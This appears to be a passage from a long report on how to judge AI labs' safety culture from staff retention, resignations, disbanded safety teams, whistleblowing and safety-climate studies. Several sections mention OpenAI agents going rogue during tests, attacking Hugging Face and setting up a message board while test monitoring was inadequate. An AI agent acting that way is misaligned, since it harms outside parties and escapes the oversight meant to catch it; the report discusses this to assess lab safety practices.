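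Two of the differences in the second column are too small to matter. Anthropic leads DeepMind by two points, but if Anthropic's figure came from 200 hires (an invented number), chance alone could move it by five or six points either way. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that the labs' small size and short history made their retention hard to assess. That article covered another SignalFire report, from August 2025, which ranked Meta best among the big technology companies because it had hired two engineers for each one who left. Three months earlier, SignalFire had ranked Meta last in its retention comparison.

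More importantly for safety culture, none of these figures separates people who resigned from people the company pushed out. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, when the people SignalFire was tracking were in their first two years, so Meta's 64% partly reflects layoffs. The figures also don't give people's reasons for leaving or separate safety teams from the rest of the company. Zeki excludes managers and executives, so its ratio wouldn't change if the head of a safety team left.

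Retention figures for individual teams are missing, and they could completely change what the company-wide rates suggest. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. In a company of 2,000, losing 14 people would lower overall retention by less than one percentage point, but these 14 were nearly half of the group most relevant here. At OpenAI's general rate of loss, about five of the 30 would have left in a year. Kokotajlo's numbers are one former employee's estimate, and some of the 14 probably left because others had. Even so, a safety team losing people much faster than the rest of the company is better evidence than any company-wide rate, because pay, share prices and the job market affect both groups and so are less likely to explain the difference.

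### The growth problem

Fast growth distorts most of the simpler measures. A lab that loses 10% of its staff each year hires 12 people for each one who leaves while it grows by 110% a year, but only two once growth slows to 10%. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026. Slower hiring could explain much of that fall, although the staff who spoke to Nolan also described sinking morale and aggressive offers from rivals.

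Growth can be taken out of the ratio with a little algebra. If a lab hires r people for each one who leaves, its growth is r − 1 times its losses, so

share leaving each year = yearly growth ÷ (hires per leaver − 1)

For OpenAI this gives 97% ÷ 4.7, or about 21% of the staff it had at the start of the year, and for Anthropic 152% ÷ 21, or about 7%. These are rough estimates, because Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022 and its ratios for these two labs cover only 2025. SignalFire's figures of 18% and 11%, which come from a different method and an earlier period, also suggest that people leave OpenAI faster than Anthropic, but we can't tell from these figures whether safety has anything to do with the difference.

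Growth matters even more for a remark by David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team who resigned in the autumn of 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, as Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports, and he observed that this made him one of its longest-serving employees. It sounds as if nearly everyone else had fled. But suppose a company doubles its headcount every year and nobody ever leaves. The share of staff with at least three and a half years' service is the company's size three and a half years ago divided by its size now:

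(1 ÷ 2)^3.5 ≈ 0.09

About 91% of Robinson's colleagues would have joined after him even if nobody had left. If people also leave at a steady rate, the 1 in this formula becomes the share who stay each year.

| Yearly growth | Yearly loss of staff | Share with at least 3.5 years' service |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount doubles | Nobody leaves | 9% |
| Headcount doubles | 20% | 4% |
| No growth | 20% | 46% |

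A company of constant size that loses a fifth of its people every year has five times the share of veterans of a company that keeps doubling and loses no one. At Zeki's growth rates, if no one left, that share would be about 9% at OpenAI, 4% at Anthropic and 43% at DeepMind. Robinson's remark therefore proves little by itself. A better question, and the kind SignalFire asked, is how many of the people who joined in the same month as Robinson are still there.

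### What people said when they left

News stories often present resignations from AI labs as one long protest. The reasons people gave are more varied.

| Who left | Lab and date | Stated reason | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | He no longer trusted the company to act responsibly around AGI | Internal practice |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Internal practice |
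| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | He wanted to do hands-on alignment research | Neither |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | He wanted more independence, and thought no lab was ready for AGI | The whole industry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising would tempt the company to break its own rules | Internal practice |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | xAI, February 2026 | Friendly farewells without a complaint | Neither |
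| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs were racing towards superintelligence | The whole industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | The pace of launches left too little care | Internal practice, and the industry |

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is on Fortune's 2024 list of safety researchers who had left the company, but he said explicitly that lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. He then joined Anthropic, a rival, so he may have had reasons to be tactful about OpenAI or to criticize it. Still, his inclusion on the list is not enough to treat his departure as evidence against OpenAI.

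The xAI departures are even harder to interpret. Wu and Ba left within two days of each other, by which point half of xAI's founders had gone, and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Neither founder raised an ethical objection in their farewells. Tech Brew (2026) saw that week's exits as a sign of a bigger ethical problem in the industry. Hitzig's resignation supports that reading, because she argued that OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", but the xAI farewells don't. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) highlighted departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same few days, and so many exits close together can easily look like a single movement.

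Coxon's account is unusual because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

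An industry-wide complaint like this is little help in ranking labs, since it applies to all of them. But Coxon also describes a belief that colleagues at Anthropic share and that shapes their decisions. That is very close to what Schein meant by an assumption, and outsiders have almost no other way to learn about a lab's assumptions. Coxon's account is still only one person's description. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon said about the danger but stayed at the company, so a belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't distinguish the people who leave from the people who remain.

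Robinson's criticism is the most useful for judging one lab. He led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he said OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged. That approach is on the reactive rung of Hudson's ladder. He described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted labs to adopt the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

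OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which gives the reply some support. But cancelling one model shortly before launch doesn't address his complaint that the company relies on dealing with problems as they emerge.

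One of the examples in Robinson's essay, OpenAI's failure to stop its agents going rogue during tests, was already public, so anyone who had already taken the Hugging Face attack into account shouldn't count it twice. His overall judgement of the 12 launches is new evidence, because few people can have seen as many from inside. It would be stronger if he gave particulars, such as a launch where testers asked for another week and didn't get it.

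爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on the resignation, quotes commenters who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This is a sensible idea, but the two numbers should be read differently. Someone who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares gives up less by resigning, so the resignation is weaker evidence of conviction. Criticism is more credible when it comes from someone who still holds a large stake, because they lose money if it hurts the company.

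Counts of public resignations need a denominator too. Suppose one lab has 300 safety staff and another has 30, 10% leave each year at both, and one in 20 of those who leave publishes a complaint. The large lab will have about three public complaints every two years, and the small one will have about one every seven years. Most of the complaints in the table are about OpenAI, which is consistent with a worse culture there, but OpenAI is also large and famous and has had many safety staff who could leave. The absence of public resignations at a small lab is very little evidence that its safety culture is good.

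### When a safety team disappears

A lab can also disband a safety team without anyone resigning. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October, when Brundage left. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded a third, the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks.

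An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. TNW had published its article without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have.

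The new arrangement could work better or worse than the old one. Specialists who sit next to the engineers may hear about problems sooner, and a separate risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. But specialists inside product or research teams may depend for their pay and promotion on managers who want to launch. Careful and careless companies both reorganise, so the reorganisation alone is weak evidence about a lab's safety culture.

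A safety team's resources are better evidence of a lab's priorities than its place in the organisation chart. When OpenAI set up Superalignment in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and press reports in 2024 said the team never got it. Breaking a specific, numerical promise is much stronger evidence of priorities than changing a team's name. Judging Preparedness in the same way would require knowing how many people assess catastrophic risk now compared with June 2026, how much computing power they have, and whether any of them can block a launch.

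TNW suggested a test of whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts in favour of the new structure, or at least against the idea that nobody was left to object. However, Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety before Jain, left in July when OpenAI moved safety back under research. Because the structure depends on who runs safety, it needs watching when that person changes.

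Other departures that summer had unrelated causes. TNW cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026. Among them, Brad Lightcap left to start something new, and Fidji Simo moved to a part-time role after a diagnosis of chronic illness.

### Why people stay

People stay at a lab for many reasons that a safety assessor shouldn't reward, so high retention doesn't show that its safety culture is good, even if departures can be a bad sign.

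Shares are an obvious reason for staff to stay. American technology companies typically hand them over in stages across four years. A recruit whose grant was worth $1 million on joining, at a company whose value has since risen tenfold, would forfeit $5 million by leaving after two years. SignalFire measured retention at that same two-year point. Anthropic is preparing for a stock market listing, so its staff have had a strong reason to stay whatever they think of its safety. If many of them leave once they can sell their shares, that won't show that the safety culture has collapsed.

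Pay also attracts people who care less about the mission. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Anthropic's Dario Amodei was worried about recruits coming for the money. The same article lists computing power, influence over what gets built and status among the reasons researchers move. Contracts can also keep people at a lab. Fortune's 2025 article mentions rival labs' strict noncompete terms, which limit where someone can work after leaving.

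Where departing staff go is little better as evidence of a lab's safety culture. SignalFire found engineers eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. That gap doesn't only reflect a preference for the more careful lab, since SignalFire expected part of it because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta. Meta scores far below DeepMind on the Future of Life Institute's index, so few of those who went there can have been looking for stricter safety.

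Retention can even rise because critics have left. In a hypothetical safety department of 100 people, 20 think the lab is reckless and 80 are content. Each year three-quarters of the critics and 5% of the others leave. In the first year 15 critics and four others go, so retention is 81%. The second year starts with five critics and 76 contented people, so the contented share has risen from 80% to 94% and a staff survey would improve. About four people from each group leave that year, and retention rises to 90%. Both measures improve even though the lab handles danger as it did before and fewer people are left to object.

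Some critics choose to stay. Hirschman wrote about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the government, partly because they thought policy would be worse without them. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and learned to discount them. A lab might keep an unhappy safety researcher for years in the same way, and she would count as a success in its retention figure. Other critics stay and get results. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described leading researchers at frontier labs openly challenging their own companies.

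### Turnover and accidents elsewhere

Researchers in other industries have studied turnover mainly as a cause of accidents, and much less as a sign of culture. Their main concern is that turnover brings in inexperienced workers. Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith (2006) compared injury claims with time on the job in Ontario, Canada, and found that workers in their first month were several times as likely to suffer an injury that kept them off work as those with more than a year in the job.

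Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because staff mistakes there endanger other people. Sung-Heui Bae, Barbara Mark and Bruce Fried (2010) studied nurse turnover in 268 hospital units in the United States. Units with moderate turnover were worse at learning as a group than units with none, and units that learned better had fewer severe medication errors. But units with low turnover had fewer patient falls than units with no turnover. Perhaps a few newcomers bring better habits or ask why things are done a certain way. The study can't establish that, and it covered only hospital units, where newcomers usually replace someone who left.

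Most newcomers at a fast-growing AI lab fill new positions rather than replace people who left. If headcount doubles in a year, half the staff at the end have been there for less than twelve months, even if nobody has resigned. They haven't seen the last incident and may not know why an inconvenient rule exists. Anthropic has this problem more than the other labs Zeki compared, because it is growing fastest, even though it has the best retention figures. An assessor worried about inexperience should look at how the lab trains new staff and who supervises its riskiest runs at night, because the number of departures would reveal very little about it.

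## What current staff say, and whether they can speak

How a lab responds when staff report a danger may be the most direct sign of its safety culture that ever reaches the public. The IAEA's definition depends on whether safety problems get the attention they deserve. A documented warning lets outsiders check this in one case, because it shows who raised the problem, who heard about it and what changed. It can also show what managers knew while they could still act on it.

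Few such warnings become public, because most people try their managers first. About three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. The public therefore mostly sees warnings that someone thinks a company ignored.

### Two employees and the monitoring of tests

On 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of the story. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while it tested their abilities. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two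 employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no new security measures.

The *Times* reporters saw the messages, so the evidence for the warning is strong. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the employees' word. Executives may have weighed the risk in a meeting that the emails don't mention. But they gave the release date as their reason, and a written choice between a safety concern and a schedule is close to what the IAEA's definition covers.

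The emails also complicate OpenAI's account of the incident. In that account, the failure was one of passing on information, because the leaders handling the July outage did not know what one of their teams had seen in May. If the *Times* is right, some executives had already heard that monitoring was inadequate and had decided to go ahead. The employees had not predicted that agents would set up a message board, but they had identified the right gap, since OpenAI later estimated that better monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach.

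*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, includes a response from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He added that it needed to improve faster, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening the safeguards on research and testing. This answers the general charge but doesn't explain what the executives did about the two emails.

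Two OpenAI employees also told the *Times* that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted very slowly. These may be the same two people who sent the emails, so their account isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

In August, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, said in Wired's coverage of the incident that the company had to change its culture. A current employee who says this under his own name is harder to dismiss than an anonymous critic or someone who has left. But blaming "culture" is also comfortable for a company in trouble, because nobody has to fault a particular decision or manager.

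The day before the *Times* story appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Within two days, outsiders learned of one staff warning that OpenAI had apparently ignored and another that it had heeded. The company may have become more careful after the attack on Hugging Face, or it may listen more readily when a fault would reach customers than when it affects only internal tests.

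Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the industry, argued the same day in a blog post, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, that OpenAI should replace its management and that "we simply cannot trust OpenAI". The emails support the narrower claim that executives put a deadline ahead of a specific and well-founded concern at least once.

### Years of warnings about security

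AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared repository did not contain its models' weights.

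In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. Taking that many engineers off other work is much better evidence that OpenAI takes security seriously than a statement would be. But the move is reactive on Hudson's ladder, because it came after nearly four years of staff complaints and within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The timing suggests that managers acted because of the attack rather than the complaints.

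These warnings were mainly about spies and thieves, and restricting access to prevent theft can make other dangers harder to spot. If engineers can see only their own project's code, a foreign government learns less from bribing one of them, but they are also less likely to notice a mistake in another team's test. A lab that restricts access therefore has to make reporting easier.

Some people outside the company who sent it warnings have also described its response. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. By 杨's account, OpenAI first objected to their methods, and its security chief wrote that it was regrettable they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose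 users' chats on a compromised device. He heard nothing through the official programme until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI, who got the report to the right engineers.

How a lab handles reports from outsiders is an imperfect guide to how its managers treat staff, partly because companies receive many worthless reports from strangers. But it has the rare advantage that outsiders can repeat the test. A researcher who finds similar flaws at five labs can report each one through the official channel and compare how long the labs take to reply and to fix the flaws.

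### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that answers the allegations they had heard.

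| Researcher | What the dispute concerns | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, for which he was OpenAI's technical contact | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for an unprecedented investigation |
| Wang | Her access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported an accidental click on a sensitive email within minutes |
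| Balesni | Contacts with other organisations about keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company insisted the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics or link the firings to METR. Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

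An outsider can't settle this from the public statements. The three may have broken clear rules, in which case a careful lab might also have fired them. Reason's just culture still allows punishment, and working on safety doesn't exempt anyone from confidentiality rules. The three may instead have broken unclear rules that many colleagues also broke, or OpenAI may have used a small violation as a pretext. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the policies in force at the time, the messages, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

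The effect on the remaining staff depends less on what happened than on what they believe happened. If they think the three lost their jobs for talking to METR, the next engineer who works with an outside evaluator will probably say less. According to the letter, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". If so, OpenAI lacks the shared understanding that Reason thought essential to trust, even if each dismissal was justified. Privacy or legal advice may prevent the company from discussing the dismissals, but it could still set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, as requested in the letter.

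Korbak and colleagues also offer some evidence in OpenAI's favour. They write that until the firings, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, although the praise also makes the firings look like a bigger change. Their account is compatible with the *Times* report, because a company can let people object freely and then ignore their objections. In Reason's terms, such a company has part of a reporting culture but no learning culture.

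The researchers worried in their letter that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. Their fear of narrower access was more justified, because the access OpenAI granted still fell short of what its chief executive had pledged.

### What keeps staff quiet

Some employees stay silent because they have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, even using facts that are already public. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" and of using such agreements to stop workers from voicing concerns, the NZ Herald reported. OpenAI had already said it would release most former staff from the terms, after a public outcry over exit documents that put departing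 employees' shares at risk.

Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections. In their letter to Sam Altman, they wrote that board members and employees had repeatedly warned that the company was sacrificing safety for profit, including by suppressing their ability to alert regulators and the public.

Confidentiality agreements are easier to defend, because a lab has real secrets and some would help attackers. But they make honest criticism vague. An engineer may be free to say that she is worried about a test, but not which test, what the model did or who ignored her. Readers then have to weigh her worry against a spokesperson's general reassurance without the details they need to judge it. The title of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expresses a reasonable frustration with the 2024 group, but confidentiality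 probably explains some of what they left out.

Staff who hold shares have a financial reason not to criticise their lab, even where no contract forbids it, because they lose money if bad publicity lowers the company's value. The most sought-after researchers have more freedom, however, because a lab that needs them will tolerate a lot from them. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable terms for receiving shares, and loose rules on what researchers may post online. A technician who maintains the test servers may know more about a monitoring gap but has far less protection, so public dissent from sought-after researchers doesn't show that everyone else feels able to speak.

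### What the law and written policies protect

California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers at frontier AI developers since January 2026, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Contracts can't take this right away. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

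SB 53 protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The two employees who emailed executives used a protected route, but a general complaint about monitoring might not have met the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. Korbak's conversations with METR, a private organisation, would probably fall outside the law, as would an interview with a journalist. An infrastructure engineer who happens to find a problem might not count as a covered employee.

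A company's own policy can fill such gaps by covering more people and more kinds of concern. Staff can rely on it more easily if it is public, because outside lawyers can read it and the company can't quietly change it. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading companies that had published its policy, and it had done so under pressure over its exit agreements. The table combines the mid-2025 position with the Future of Life Institute's 2026 findings.

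| Company | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published |
| Anthropic | Not public in mid-2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public in mid-2025; the company gave the Institute some details |
| xAI | Not public in mid-2025; its safety framework promises to protect whistleblowers |
| Mistral | Not public in mid-2025 |
| Meta | Reviewers rated its quality as reasonable in 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Reviewers saw no clear reporting channel in 2026 |

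Some of the mid-2025 entries may be out of date, since SB 53 has given companies a reason to write or revise their policies. Publishing a policy is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. OpenAI, for example, has the longest-standing public policy in the table and the most public disputes about staff who spoke up.

Meta shows how far a company's practice can diverge from its policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta had weakened it by holding the former director who wrote a memoir to a non-disparagement agreement and by stifling dissent in other ways. Meta could enforce the agreement without breaking its policy, because whistleblowing policies cover reports of wrongdoing through approved channels, and she had published a book. Her case was not about the dangers of AI either. But an employee deciding whether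 to report a problem is unlikely to make such fine legal distinctions, and will remember that Meta tried to silence a critic.

Outsiders would learn more from figures on how a company uses its policy than from the policy's text. Large developers must already track reports to send the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. They could publish how many reports they received in a year, how many led to a change, how long the first reply took, and how many of the people who gave their names still worked there a year later. Edmondson's hospital study suggests that a high number of reports is not in itself a bad sign. The directors of a 3,000-person lab should worry more if it received no reports in a year than if it received 60.

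### What a petition can show

Open letters let staff speak as a group, which makes it harder for a company to punish any one of them. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition about the speed of AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

So many signatures could show that staff feel safe enough to disagree in public, or that they have given up on persuading their managers in private. The petition's subject makes the second explanation less convincing. No single lab can set the pace of the whole industry, so staff who wanted coordination had good reason to address the public and other companies as well as their own managers. A petition demanding that OpenAI monitor its tests would have been much stronger evidence that its internal channels had failed.

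The total also needs to be compared with the number of employees. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees (an assumed figure), 394 would be about 8% of them. By comparison, more than 90% threatened to leave in November 2023 unless Sam Altman returned. Some of the other 92% will have agreed with the petition but been too busy, too junior or too worried to sign, so they can't all be counted as opponents.

Whether staff sign by name is also informative. Every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 group's open letter did so anonymously. When many current staff sign by name, they probably expect to keep their jobs. Outsiders can later check whether they were right by comparing the share of named signatories who are still at the company with the same share among similar colleagues who did not sign.

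A company's response to staff objections is better evidence than the number of staff who object. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions ultimately reflect what it sees in its own technology. If the staff are right, they influence the company's politics, but that doesn't show that managers would delay a test at an engineer's request.

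### Whom the public hears from

Public evidence from current staff comes from a biased sample. Employees who are satisfied with how managers handled their warnings rarely contact journalists, and journalists have less reason to report a warning that led to a quiet fix. Companies, in turn, select favorable accounts. When OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi, "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing", readers couldn't tell how a typical employee would have described that debate.

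A lab that ignores more warnings can still get less bad press if its staff are afraid to speak. Suppose staff at each of two labs raise 200 warnings a year, and managers ignore 20 of them at Lab A and 80 at Lab B. If 5% of ignored warnings reach the press, Lab A will have one bad story a year and Lab B four, which ranks the labs correctly. But if people at Lab B are afraid and only 1% of its ignored warnings get out, it will have 0.8 bad stories a year, slightly fewer than Lab A.

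Even Lab A, which acts on nine out of ten warnings, would look worse than it is. If 0.5% of the 180 warnings it heeded also became public, that would add 0.9 good stories a year. Slightly more than half of the stories would then be about ignored warnings.

Staff who say nothing in public may therefore be calm or afraid. An anonymous survey could help show which, if the lab published the results. Without one, outsiders can follow what happens to the few people who criticise a lab under their own names while still working there. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did so at Anthropic in September 2026, when they endorsed parts of a departing colleague's warning. If a year later they still have their jobs and responsibilities and are still willing to speak, other staff will have some reason to think that they can speak too.

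## Whether any measure predicts accidents, and what happens when it becomes a target

If labs did publish anonymous staff surveys, readers would still need to know whether labs with good scores have fewer accidents. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that researchers in other industries had struggled for 25 years to find evidence linking safety climate to safety performance. Later researchers pooled dozens of studies and found a modest link.

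### What the pooled studies found

The pooled results are correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two things vary together. A correlation of −1 would mean that accidents fell in exact proportion to rises in climate scores. A correlation of 0 would mean that a workplace's score didn't help predict its accidents.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between the climate scores of groups, such as teams or sites, and their accidents and injuries, across 13 samples covering 421 groups. For individual workers the correlation was only −0.14, partly because one person's opinion is a poor guide to a whole workplace and partly because most people have no accident in a given year.

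Christian and colleagues found that the link between a group's safety climate and its injuries was stronger in studies that used medical or official records (−0.42) than in studies that relied on workers' own accounts (−0.21, from only two samples). So the link isn't explained by unhappy workers both criticising their managers and remembering more injuries. Under-reporting probably hides part of the link, since construction firms with poor climates left more injuries out of their logs.

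*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) used only studies that showed whether the injuries came before or after the survey. In 11 samples covering 448 groups, group safety climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. Results varied so much between studies that the true correlation was estimated to range from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some workplaces a good score may not predict fewer injuries. Answers about managers' commitment to safety had the strongest correlation with later injuries, at −0.30, and it was the only one that was consistent across settings.

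Both research teams adjusted the size of their correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. The unadjusted figures, −0.34 for Christian and colleagues and −0.22 for Beus and colleagues, matter more to anyone relying on a real questionnaire.

### The survey of American nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) comes closest to testing whether a measure of safety culture predicts accidents in a high-hazard industry. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each American nuclear site received a survey about nuclear safety. Usable answers came from 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance that year and the next.

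The overall score had statistically significant correlations with performance, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45, in 13 of the 22 comparisons. Chance alone would have produced about one. However, some of the performance measures overlap, and several depend on inspectors' opinions about matters close to safety culture, so the correlations partly reflect two groups of people judging the same thing. The correlation with unplanned emergency shutdowns is more convincing because a shutdown is a physical event and the correlation appeared in both years.

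The overall score had no significant link with ordinary workplace accidents in either year. Most of the survey was about the reactor rather than falls and cuts, which makes this result less surprising. Managers at BP made the reverse mistake when they took a falling injury rate as reassurance about the risk of explosions. A lab that wants to know about the danger from its internal tests should likewise ask staff about those tests, not about "safety" in general.

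Nearly everyone agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" (the average answer was 6.54 out of 7), and these answers were the weakest indicator of a plant's performance. This suggests that Zohar was right to ask workers what they had noticed rather than what they believed.

The study also suggests that more reports aren't always a good sign, as they were in Edmondson's hospitals, where better-led units recorded more errors. At plants where staff saw less of a questioning attitude among colleagues, the regulator received more safety complaints, both in the same year (−0.41) and in the next (−0.48). An operator who goes to the regulator may have given up on getting the fair hearing that a nurse probably expects when she tells her own manager about a mistake. An AI lab should therefore count internal reports and outside complaints separately.

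### What a correlation of this size says about one organisation

A correlation of −0.34 means that differences in climate account for about 12% of the variation in accidents (0.34 squared). Someone judging a particular company needs a different figure, which is how often the better scorer of two organisations also has the better safety record. If scores and records both follow bell curves, the answer is

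chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where r is the correlation without its minus sign and the angle is in radians. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for an above-average score, comparing organisations with good records to those with bad ones.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Chance that the better scorer has the better record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.22 | 57% | 1.3 |
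| Nuclear survey and power production lost to unplanned events the next year (Morrow and colleagues) | −0.31 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Group climate and accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.34 | 61% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear survey and chemical impurities in plant systems the next year (Morrow and colleagues) | −0.45 | 65% | 1.8 |

An engineer who chose between two job offers by comparing surveys of this quality would pick the less safe employer about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This estimate is rough because accident counts don't follow a bell curve, and an extremely low score is more informative than one just below average.

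The same weak link can be useful to someone who makes many decisions. A regulator that can inspect only 100 of its 500 sites would find more problems by choosing those with the lowest scores than by choosing at random, even though many of the inspections would find nothing wrong.

None of these studies supports a pass mark. Morrow and colleagues point out that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. The Future of Life Institute suggests that 70% of staff should feel able to raise concerns. That is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has shown that accidents become more common when fewer do.

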